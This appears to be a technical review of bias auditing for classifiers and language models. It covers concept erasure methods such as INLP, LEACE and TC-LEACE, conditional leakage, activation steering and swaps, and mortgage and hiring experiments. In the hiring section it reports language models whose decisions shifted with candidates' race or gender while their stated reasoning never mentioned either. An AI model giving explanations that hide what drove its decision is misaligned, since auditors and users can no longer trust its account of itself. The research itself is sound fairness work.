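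Suppose the auditor deletes the probe's direction, (0.5, 1), from the activations of two nurses, a woman at (0.5, 2) and a man at (0.5, −2). Her activations become (−0.4, 0.2) and his become (1.2, −0.6). A fair classifier that uses only the first coordinate gave them the same score before the deletion, but now labels the woman a professor and the man a nurse. Later rounds of deletion can't repair this because each coordinate now mixes occupation and gender.

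Kumar and colleagues tested INLP, which repeats this train-and-delete step, on several datasets, including two of tweets. In one, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the protected attribute was gender. In the other, the task was to classify sentiment, and the attribute was race. They first trained classifiers on examples from a single gender or race, so the classifiers could not learn to use the attribute. A good removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. But whenever the attribute was correlated with the task label in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

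Stopping INLP earlier doesn't necessarily help. In a synthetic task, the researchers could edit the unwanted feature directly in the text. When the feature agreed with the task label 80% of the time and they stopped INLP as soon as accuracy fell, changing the feature shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The classifier depended on the feature more after INLP than before.

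They also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns to do its task while making a gender or race probe fail. On the tweets, it did not significantly reduce the classifier's dependence on either attribute compared with ordinary training. They measured this dependence with a spuriousness score, which compares the classifier's accuracy on people who go against the association with that of a classifier that doesn't use the attribute. For example, if a classifier is right about 60% of male nurses and female professors, and one that doesn't use gender is right about 80% of them, the score is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25.

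These experiments predate LEACE, which edits the activations far less than INLP does. But LEACE also removes some occupational information when gender and occupation are associated, so the sanity check that Kumar and colleagues propose is worth applying to LEACE too. The check applies the eraser to a fair classifier and tests whether the classifier is still fair afterwards.

### Equal averages and unequal decisions

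Linear guardedness is a condition on activations, but an auditor usually cares about the labels a classifier produces from them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that guarding the activations can also protect the output for classifiers with two labels, but does not guarantee this for classifiers with more.

The positive result starts from activations on which no linear classifier with a cut-off can predict gender better than a constant guess. An occupation classifier's yes-or-no answer is also the output of a linear classifier with a cut-off. If that answer revealed gender, the occupation classifier could be used to predict gender better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

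That assumption is stronger than what LEACE provides, because women and men can have equal average scores but different shares above a cut-off. Suppose half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the men are at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded. A classifier that adds the two coordinates and outputs "yes" when the sum is above 1 still outputs "yes" for half the women and none of the men.

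With four labels, the predicted occupation can reveal a person's gender completely. If each of the four points is a different occupation, a linear classifier can give every point its own label, so each label belongs to only one gender. Each occupation's score still has the same average for women and men. But the classifier has to pick the highest of the four scores, as every classifier of this kind does, and that step is nonlinear.

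Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever flat boundaries divide the activations into regions that each contain only one gender. They don't show that training would find it, and real activations won't divide so neatly. Still, the biographies cover 28 occupations, so a classifier has many more boundaries to use than it would in a yes-or-no task.

### Nurses and professors

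A more ordinary example needs only an association between gender and occupation, not unusual clusters. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or professors. Nurses make up 90% of the women and 10% of the men. A fair classifier gives every professor a score of 0 and every nurse a score of 1, and labels anyone above 0.5 a nurse.

The women's average score is 0.9 and the men's is 0.1. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. Suppose the eraser leaves the men's scores unchanged and keeps nurses 1 point above professors in both groups. If female professors score *f*, female nurses score *f* + 1, and the women's average is *f* + 0.9. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives *f* = −0.8.

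| Group | Share of dataset | Score before | Score after | Label after, with the cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 45% | 0 | 0 | Professor |
| Male nurses | 5% | 1 | 1 | Nurse |
| Female professors | 5% | 0 | −0.8 | Professor |
| Female nurses | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | Professor |

A linear gender probe trained on the new scores gives them a weight of zero, because women and men both average 0.1, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. But the classifier now rejects every female nurse and accepts every male nurse. Within each profession, women score 0.8 below men, so anyone who knows a person's profession can infer their gender from the score without error.

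Moving the cut to 0.1 would make every label in the table correct again. LEACE would have the same effect, because it preserves the overall average and would therefore place all four scores 0.4 higher. In real data, however, scores vary within each group. If their standard deviation is 0.25, the original classifier is right 97.7% of the time. After the erasure, with the cut at 0.1, it correctly classifies about 65.5% of female nurses and male professors, and nearly all male nurses and female professors. Overall accuracy drops to 69%, and the classifier recognizes male nurses 34 percentage points more often than female ones.

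The eraser can lower women's scores without being given anyone's gender because the activations contain it. Suppose a second coordinate, perhaps encoding pronouns, is 1 for women and 0 for men. LEACE calculates that the nurse score is on average 0.8 higher for women, and subtracts 0.8 times the coordinate from the score (apart from a constant). It also makes the second coordinate the same for everyone. The original score wasn't calculated from gender and the new one is, so LEACE fails the sanity check in this case.

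The eraser could also equalize the averages by leaving professors of both genders at 0 and moving female nurses to 0.11, since 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.1. Female nurses would still score far below male nurses.

### The same conflict in any erased activations

He and colleagues, whose work is a preprint, show that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of this example. Their argument uses the law of total covariance, which splits an overall covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. Let *q* be the share of nurses, and code women as 1 and men as 0. Let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the covariances between the activations and gender among professors and among nurses. Let *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ be the average activations in the two professions, and *ρ*₀ and *ρ*₁ the shares of women. Then

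Cov(activations, gender) = (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *q**c*₁ + *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀).

The first two terms measure how activations vary with gender within each profession. The last term measures the variation with gender that arises because professions differ in their activations and their shares of women.

In the table, *q* is 0.5 and the shares of women are 0.1 and 0.9. The covariance within each profession is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.072. Nurses average 0.28 and professors −0.08, so the last term is 0.25 × 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.072. The terms sum to zero.

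Erasure always makes the total zero. If the professions have different shares of women and their average activations still differ, the last term isn't zero, so the within-profession terms must cancel it. An eraser must therefore either remove the linear signal that separates nurses from professors or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession.

Full nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict between independence and separation, but for activations instead of labels. He et al. prove that if activations are completely independent of gender but still contain information about an occupation associated with gender, then activations and gender must be related within at least one occupation.

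Leakage within occupations can also survive when gender and occupation are unrelated. Among nurses, gender might show up in words about different wards, and among professors in words about different fields of study. LEACE removes only one of these two directions when the protected attribute has two values. If a direction points towards women among nurses and equally strongly towards men among professors, its covariances with gender in the two groups can cancel before any erasure, and LEACE then leaves the activations unchanged.

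### What the occupation alone reveals

If 90% of nurses are women, knowing that someone is a nurse tells you a lot about their gender. An audit has to separate this from the additional information about gender in the activations, which is the conditional leakage.

The best AUROC for gender that anyone can reach from the task label alone is

1/2 + |*b*|/2,

where *b* is the difference between the two groups' rates of the task label. Here *b* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.90. You can check this by picking a random woman and a random man and guessing that the nurse is the woman. She is a nurse and he is a professor in 81% of pairs. In another 18%, they share a profession and the guess is a coin toss, which adds 9 points.

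Conditional AUROC compares women only with men in the same occupation. The auditor calculates the AUROC within each occupation and averages the results, weighting each occupation by its number of woman–man pairs. An attacker who knows nothing beyond the occupation scores 0.5.

Some auditors instead attack the activations without using the occupation and report no additional leakage if the result is below the ceiling. A result above the ceiling does prove that the activations reveal more than the occupation, but a result below it is inconclusive. In the table, ranking people by their erased scores puts a woman above a man only when she is a nurse and he is a professor. This gives an AUROC of 0.81, below the ceiling of 0.90. Yet within each profession, every man scores higher than every woman, so reversing the score there gives a conditional AUROC of 1.0.

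This doesn't show up in the overall AUROC because only 18% of the pairs share an occupation. The more strongly gender is associated with occupation, the less these pairs count towards the overall AUROC and the easier they are to overlook in an audit.

The conditional measure can also miss a leak. A result near 0.5 could mean that the attacker was too weak, or that averaging over many occupations hid a serious leak in one of them. An auditor should therefore report the result separately for each occupation with enough women and men to give a meaningful figure.

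### Chest X-rays that pass two audits

He and colleagues tested these ideas on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The classifier had to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A chest tube is sensitive medical information but not a demographic characteristic, so the experiment is evidence about erasure in general and not about racial or gender bias.

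The task and attribute were strongly associated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, which puts the ceiling at 0.886. The researchers converted the images to activations with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and fitted LEACE on one set of patients. They trained attackers on the erased activations of a second set and tested them on a third. Each attacker was a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The conditional attacker also received the diagnosis.

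| AUROC | Original activations | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, from activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |

The erased activations passed both usual audits. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack scored 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797.

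LEACE impaired diagnosis by linear classifiers much more than by nonlinear ones, so it had mostly hidden the diagnostic information from linear classifiers without destroying it. Before erasure, the linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a pneumothorax was 0.063 higher for patients with a tube than for patients without one. Afterwards, it was 0.194 lower. The patients who fit the usual association between tube and pneumothorax had become harder to diagnose, just as female nurses became harder to classify in the nurse example.

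An auditor can estimate this loss before erasing anything. Suppose nurses score *d* standard deviations above professors within each gender. The fair classifier tells female nurses from male professors with an AUROC of Φ(*d*/√2) before erasure and Φ((1 − |*b*|)*d*/√2) after it. In the earlier example, with *d* = 4 and *b* = 0.8, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.71. He and colleagues used a more general version of this formula to predict how much of the X-ray classifier's loss would come from comparing patients with and without tubes. They predicted 0.146 and measured 0.128. The formula overestimates the loss partly because LEACE doesn't fully equalize the averages on new patients.

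Another method made the leakage worse. It uses each patient's recorded attribute to subtract the average difference between people with and without tubes. In the nurse example, this would subtract 0.8 from every woman's score and produce the table exactly, creating a difference within each profession. On the X-rays, the method raised a neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical model.

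The result covers one pair of attributes in one dataset, and only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. The researchers had also explored the same data before settling on their analysis plan. Neither the small sample nor the earlier exploration seems likely to fully explain leakage this large, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Faces, with weaker associations

To test more combinations, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They treated one attribute as the task and another as the one to hide, for instance smiling and high cheekbones. Most of these attributes aren't sensitive and only stand in for sensitive ones. A few pairs hide the label "Male", but the main results average over all 85 pairs.

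After LEACE, the linear probe scored 0.5 on its own fitting data for every pair and each of four general-purpose image models. Linear attackers averaged only 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces. But the stronger attackers reached a conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model, and LEACE left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage.

Most of that leakage is nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker that knew the task label averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 in the third with the strongest associations, consistent with the theorem's prediction that linear leakage grows with the association. The difference between the overall and conditional audits was also small for most pairs, about 0.003 on average, because most of the attributes are only weakly associated. The X-rays are therefore the better guide to strongly segregated occupations such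 as nursing. CelebA mainly shows that a linear probe's failure is little evidence that nonlinear readers will fail too.

### Erasing within each occupation

If the auditor wants to prevent leakage within occupations, the builder can use TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE proposed by He et al. that calculates the covariance with gender separately for each task label. It removes the resulting within-label directions, up to two for a two-label task, with the smallest possible edit. Fitting it requires examples labeled for both gender and task, but the builder can apply it to people with neither label.

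In the nurse example, TC-LEACE leaves the occupation score at 0 for professors and 1 for nurses. It replaces the gender coordinate with the share of women in each profession, 0.1 for professors and 0.9 for nurses. A probe can still predict that a nurse is probably a woman, but it can't distinguish female nurses from male ones.

On the X-rays, TC-LEACE raised the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.865, compared with 0.907 before any erasure. The classifier also improved on images without tubes, from 0.808 to 0.854. Keeping the tube as a shortcut may therefore account for some of the overall gain, since tubes predict the diagnosis, but not all of it. On the faces, the average improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the benefit appeared mostly in strongly associated pairs.

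TC-LEACE does not hide the overall association. The attack that used only activations scored 0.857 on the X-rays, higher than after LEACE, because TC-LEACE keeps what the diagnosis reveals about the tube. An auditor who used that attack to compare the two erasers would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more about patients with the same diagnosis. But TC-LEACE is the wrong tool for stopping another team from guessing gender at all, because the higher score is a real disadvantage for that goal.

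TC-LEACE doesn't stop nonlinear attackers either. On the X-rays, its conditional AUROC was 0.767, almost the same as LEACE's 0.771. Its main advantage over LEACE in this experiment is higher accuracy for linear classifiers, with about the same leakage.

Applying it to the biographies would be harder. He and colleagues tested tasks with two labels, and 28 occupations could require up to 28 directions. Each direction also needs enough women and men in its occupation. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 biographies, 15% of them women's, and the activations have 768 dimensions. Their rough formula for the error on new data allows a linear probe to reach an AUROC of up to 0.96 within that occupation if the original gender signal was strong. A real probe would do worse because it also has to learn from limited data, but the guarantee would be very weak.

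### Three reasons the signal survives

When a gender probe succeeds after erasure, the remedy depends on where the signal came from.

| Source | How to isolate it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Error from fitting on a finite sample | Refit the eraser on the activations it will edit and see how far leakage falls | More labelled examples, especially from rare groups |
| Linear signal within occupations | Run a linear probe within each occupation after that refit | An eraser fitted within occupations |
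| Nonlinear signal | Compare a nonlinear probe with a linear one | A nonlinear eraser, or limits on who can use the activations |

He and colleagues ran the first two checks on the X-rays. When they fitted LEACE on one set of patients and applied it to others, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.608 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.604 among those with one. The scores fell to 0.564 and 0.530 when they fitted LEACE on the same activations that it edited, so fitting error had caused part of the leakage. The rest was linear signal within each diagnosis, and TC-LEACE fitted the same way reduced the scores to 0.502 and 0.483, about chance.

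A neural network attacker still recovered some of the signal after every erasure step. Its conditional AUROC was 0.771 after LEACE on new patients, 0.740 after LEACE fitted on the edited activations, and 0.655 after TC-LEACE fitted on those same activations. Linear attackers were at chance by the last step, so the 0.655 must come from nonlinear signal. The size of each drop may depend on the order of the steps, so the drops are not exact shares of the leakage.

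TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE against the neural network largely disappeared on new patients, probably in part because only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available to estimate one of its two directions. Among patients without a pneumothorax, even the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

The same distinctions help explain the result for the biographies in *LEACE*, where refitting the occupation classifier brought back most of the gap between women and men. The refitted classifier's linear scores could use linear differences between women and men within occupations, without a nonlinear probe's ability to read gender. Picking the highest of the 28 scores could also expose differences that no single score shows on average. Fitting error may have contributed too. The published gaps don't separate these explanations, but a gender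 probe trained and tested within each occupation would test the first directly.

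## Testing whether the remaining signal can change decisions

If a probe can still detect gender in the activations after a repair, the auditor needs to know whether the remaining signal could affect anyone's result. The auditor can shift activations from one group's average towards the other's, swap activations between two versions of the same input, retrain the final classifier, or test it on people for whom gender and occupation are associated differently. If a decision changes in any of these tests, the signal can affect decisions under that test's conditions, but the auditor needs more evidence to show that it does so in ordinary use.

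### Adding the difference between groups

To steer a model, the auditor subtracts the men's average activation from the women's and adds a multiple of the result to an individual's activation:

new activation = old activation + *α* × (women's average − men's average).

The rest of the network then runs as usual. With *α* = 1, a man's activation moves by the average difference between the groups, and larger values move it further.

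If the layer feeds a linear classifier, steering adds little to what the auditor already knows. In the two-neuron example, the classifier scores "nurse" along (0.6, 0.8), and the difference between the two nurses is (0.4, 0.8). Each unit of *α* therefore adds 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88 to the score, which is the gap the auditor had already measured. Setting *α* to 10 only multiplies that gap by ten, to 8.8. When nonlinear layers follow, the score may not change in proportion to *α*. A small *α* may have no effect while a large one reverses the decision, so the result means little without the value of *α*.

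Ahsan and Wallace steered with SAE features instead of group averages. They gave two Gemma-2 models summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient might become belligerent. Strengthening the feature for Black identity raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, even though the models then described the patient as white in 80% and 100% of their answers. The effect is therefore hard to attribute to steering in general. However, they chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, which favours large effects.

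### Swapping activations between paired inputs

In a swap, the auditor runs two versions of an input, for example one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and copies activations from one run into the other. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying everything the rest of the network depends on has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Swapping every position in a layer, or the last activation before the output, is a complete swap of this kind. If the two versions already receive the same score, a complete swap will not change it.

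Swapping only part of a layer between paired inputs can reveal effects that cancel in the final score. Suppose changing the name lowers a score by 0.5 through one part of a layer and raises it by 0.5 through the rest. The paired inputs get equal scores, so the classifier looks fair, but swapping only the first part lowers the score by 0.5. A later change to the network could disturb one effect and expose the other.

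Searching for the part of an activation with the largest effect can exaggerate the problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions until swapping them produces the other input's answer. On a benchmark called CausalGym, its score was typically two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor who reports the effect of a learned part should also report the effect of swapping the whole activation.

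Partial swaps can also create activations that no real input produces. Suppose every real activation lies within distance 1 of the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen for almost any shape of data and reports similar shifts in real language models. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate parts of the network that real inputs leave idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce the expected answer through such a dormant pathway.

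Nguyen and Tan used DAS to study race in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They asked Google's Gemma 2B to accept or reject fictional university applicants whose names suggested their race. In the best layer, 500 of the 2,048 dimensions appeared to carry race. Swapping the values in these dimensions between applicants gave the same decision as swapping the names in up to 85% of test cases. They then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average over all races. As a control, they removed 500 random dimensions.

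| Acceptance rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Race dimensions averaged | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Random dimensions removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging cut the measure of inequality by more than half, but it also turned a 12-point Black–White gap into a 5-point gap in the opposite direction. Removing random dimensions made the model reject everyone, which gives a perfect inequality score of zero. A rejection after an intervention is therefore not by itself evidence of a racial effect.

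### Refitting the classifier

Another test is to retrain only the final layer on the original data, as Orgad and colleagues did, and measure the gaps again. The auditor should do the same with the unrepaired classifier, because retraining can change the gaps even without a repair.

One repair that Orgad and colleagues tried made things worse. They repeated biographies from the under-represented gender until every occupation had equal numbers of women and men. Before the refit, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in women's favour was 0.73, slightly below the unrepaired model's 0.76. After the refit, it was 0.81, above the unrepaired model's 0.78. Gender was also much easier to read, with a readability score of 8.52 instead of 4.12.

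Across their occupation models, readability explained about 5% of the variation in the total true-positive-rate gap before refitting and 45% afterwards. A probe can therefore roughly indicate how much of the gap retraining could bring back.

If the gap returns, ordinary training can use the remaining signal, and another team that retrains the classifier will probably restore the bias. The result doesn't show that the current classifier uses the signal. If the gap stays closed, the finding applies only to the type of classifier and training data tested. In the professor-and-nurse task, a refitted classifier could easily ignore the gender signal because the occupations were easy to tell apart.

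### Data with a different association

An auditor can resample the original data to change how gender and occupation are associated. As with a balanced set, this only changes how much each group's accuracy counts toward overall accuracy, so an auditor who has measured accuracy for each combination of occupation and gender can calculate the new overall accuracy without running the classifier again.

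Data from another source is more informative because the accuracy within each group can change too. For instance, biographies from a different website may signal gender in other ways. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts from medical imaging models narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the original setting, but this fairness did not carry over to data from other settings.

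Linear erasure can fail when the population changes, because the eraser still uses the averages from the data used to fit it. In the earlier example of nurses and professors, 90% of the women and 10% of the men were nurses, and the eraser lowered every woman's nurse score by 0.8 to equalize the averages. In a population where half of each gender are nurses, the same eraser leaves the women with an average score of −0.3 and the men with 0.5. A linear gender probe can then reach an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 on the fitting data, so an audit on the original population would not have found this signal.

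### Mortgage decisions that looked fair

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft from May 2026, is the most detailed attempt to show that a hidden racial signal can change decisions. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit-score range, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one carried a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans, from lists of 15 each. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

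The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so any average effect of the names with this prompt was small. The model's confidence was also similar for both groups. Approvals rose with credit score, so the similar approval rates didn't come from random answers.

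Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the two versions' activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and averaged the difference over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and finally suppresses.

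Their other measurements suggest a less dramatic explanation. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth probably comes from the activations themselves growing. In the last layer, the activations for the two versions also became slightly less similar in direction, which is hard to reconcile with a step that specifically removes racial differences. If the last measurement came after the model's final rescaling of the activations, that rescaling could explain most of the drop.

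The steering test used 100 pairs of applications. The model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. The test added the average Black-minus-White difference to the 32 approved applications with White-associated names, at strengths from 5 to 40. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned nearly all of them into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

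Moving denied applications with Black-associated names towards the White average produced few approvals, as did moving those with White-associated names towards the Black average.

Tripathy and Buckmann treat the asymmetry as a sign of directional bias. Any direction that lowers the chance of approval would produce part of it, because adding such a direction can turn approvals into denials but not the reverse. That doesn't explain why subtracting the direction turned so few denials into approvals. The denied applicants may have been too far from approval, since the model denied nearly three quarters of all applications and some applicants had very low credit scores. Comparing approvals and denials that were equally close to the decision threshold would help settle this.

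The model's later layers had the largest racial difference but barely responded to steering. To check whether that difference was noise, the researchers took it from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. The difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They also ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference between these pairs was much smaller, and adding it reversed far fewer approvals.

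The results varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups equally while its internal difference grew, but steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B treated the groups equally too, but steering did not reliably reverse its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the two permitted answers together received less than half of the probability, so steering had made the model incoherent.

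The researchers also searched for a race feature, using SAEs with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma-3. They estimated how much each feature's activation differed between the two groups of names after accounting for the financial details. None of the features with the largest differences had a meaning related to race. The researchers suggest that the signal may be spread over many features or that the SAEs were too small. The signal could also be mostly in the reconstruction error, since it is only about 1% of the activation's size. SAE size can't be the whole explanation, because Ahsan and Wallace found race features with SAEs of the same size. However, their hospital notes gave more evidence of race than a name does, and their models were from an earlier generation.

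### How much the steering result proves

The smallest push in the mortgage experiment was five times the average difference between the groups. The paired applications already contain the natural difference, and it produced no measurable gap. At a strength of 40, the added vector was about 40% as long as the original activation. If the two are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is about 0.93, where 1 means no change in direction. Real applications may never produce activations like this.

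*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contains a check that auditors can copy. It compared how far its interventions moved a Gemma 3 model's activations with how much activations vary between ordinary inputs. The changed activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length. For pairs of ordinary inputs, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for relative length. The lengths were therefore within the normal range, but a similarity just above 0.99 would be outside it. Auditors should measure the normal range on the same model, layer and task that they are auditing. They should also measure it along the steering direction, because a push can be extreme in that direction while barely changing the overall length.

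The placebo test partly answers this objection by showing that a consistent difference appears when names differ by race and mostly averages out when they don't. But the placebo vector is shorter, so the same strength gives a smaller push. The draft reports no placebo or random vector scaled to the same length, so it can't rule out that any push of that size would cause denials. Nguyen and Tan's random control makes this a realistic concern.

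The data may already contain a better control. Pushing approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average uses a vector of exactly the same length. If those applications were still approved, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The draft seems to report few reversals among these applications, but its wording confuses them with the denied ones.

The later-layer result is good evidence that the late difference contains something relevant to the decision. It doesn't show that the signal is stronger there, because the layer-46 vector is much longer than the layer-24 vector and the draft mentions no rescaling. It also doesn't show that late layers have learned to suppress race. They might respond weakly to any vector of that relative size, since less of the network remains to process it.

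The experiment therefore supports the claim that, at least for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, a direction related to the names can change mortgage decisions if the activations are pushed far enough. It does not show that the model used race in the original 1,500 pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changes to the prompt and light additional training could undo the parity, so this capacity is not purely theoretical.

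Removing a signal tells an auditor more about whether a classifier uses it than strengthening it does. Ahsan and Wallace's race features had large effects when strengthened, but ablating them changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9% on more realistic clinical tasks. A patient's stated race affected the models' responses in all of those tasks, so the models must have relied mostly on information that the ablated features didn't capture. Telling the models to ignore race reduced this effect in four of five cases, while ablation reduced it slightly in two.

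### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found more direct evidence that a racial signal affects decisions. They gave language models real résumés with varied names and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results across the four.

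With a simple prompt, the four open models showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. The next prompts added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When those models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

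Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who tested only for discrimination in the opposite direction would have missed it. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the cause either. In one test, changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either one.

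To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks estimated race and gender directions from a separate set of short, artificial texts. They divided the difference between group averages by each neuron's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction *u*. At every word and in every layer, they then applied

new activation = old activation − (component along *u* − *m*) × *u*,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average components.

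Setting both groups to their midpoint changes the component much less than setting them to zero when both averages are far from zero and close together. If one group averages 100 along the direction and the other 102, setting everyone to zero moves them by about 100, while setting everyone to 101 moves them by about 1. In early trials, setting the component to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, although it worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral.

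The midpoint edit reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. In settings that were already unbiased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. The drop for Gemma-3 12B is large enough that an auditor would need to check that the edited model still performs its task adequately.

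The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names but mentioned a college. The models had favoured candidates affiliated with Georgetown or Emory less than those affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. A college can also signal prestige or region, but a direction estimated from names and explicit information about race removed most of the gap. By contrast, Nguyen and Tan's race dimensions stopped working when the prompt listed the applicant's details instead of giving them in a paragraph. The auditor should therefore repeat the test in every format the system will receive.

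This is stronger evidence than the mortgage experiment that models use the signal, because the gaps arose from ordinary text and shrinking the natural differences along the race and gender directions removed most of them. However, the edit is broad, and the directions may include other differences between the groups, such as social class. The experiments also covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

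The hiring results also give auditors reason to trust the parity in the mortgage study less. That parity was measured with one short prompt, and the hiring models had looked nearly as fair until the researchers added a company description.

### The order of the tests

An auditor should start with the tests closest to real use. A gap in those tests is enough to withhold approval, whatever the activations contain. Conditional AUROC can show which occupations to examine first in the later tests.

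| Order | Test | Result that should stop the sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes within each occupation, and paired inputs in realistic prompts | A gap that may exceed the limit set beforehand |
| 2 | Data from other sources where the system will run | The same, in any of those settings |
| 3 | Refit of the final layer, with the unrepaired classifier as a comparison | The gap returns and someone may retrain the classifier or reuse its activations |
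| 4 | Moving the group direction to its midpoint | A gap appears that cancelling effects had hidden |
| 5 | Swaps and steering within the normal range of activations | Decisions change more than under random pushes of the same length |

In the first two tests, the auditor should compare the limit with the end of the confidence interval farthest from zero rather than with the measured gap. The 1,500 mortgage pairs would satisfy a limit of 1 percentage point, but the 100 pairs in the steering sample would not, even though their approval rates differed by only 1 point, because the uncertainty is about four times as large.

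If decisions change only under pushes far outside the normal range, the auditor can still approve a classifier whose weights and prompt will stay fixed. The approval should lapse if either changes. Gemma-3 would pass the first test on the mortgage prompt that Tripathy and Buckmann used, but it would still need testing with the lender's real prompts and applications. If the lender's staff could rewrite the prompt or retrain the model without a new audit, the fragility that Tripathy and Buckmann found should be enough reason to withhold approval.
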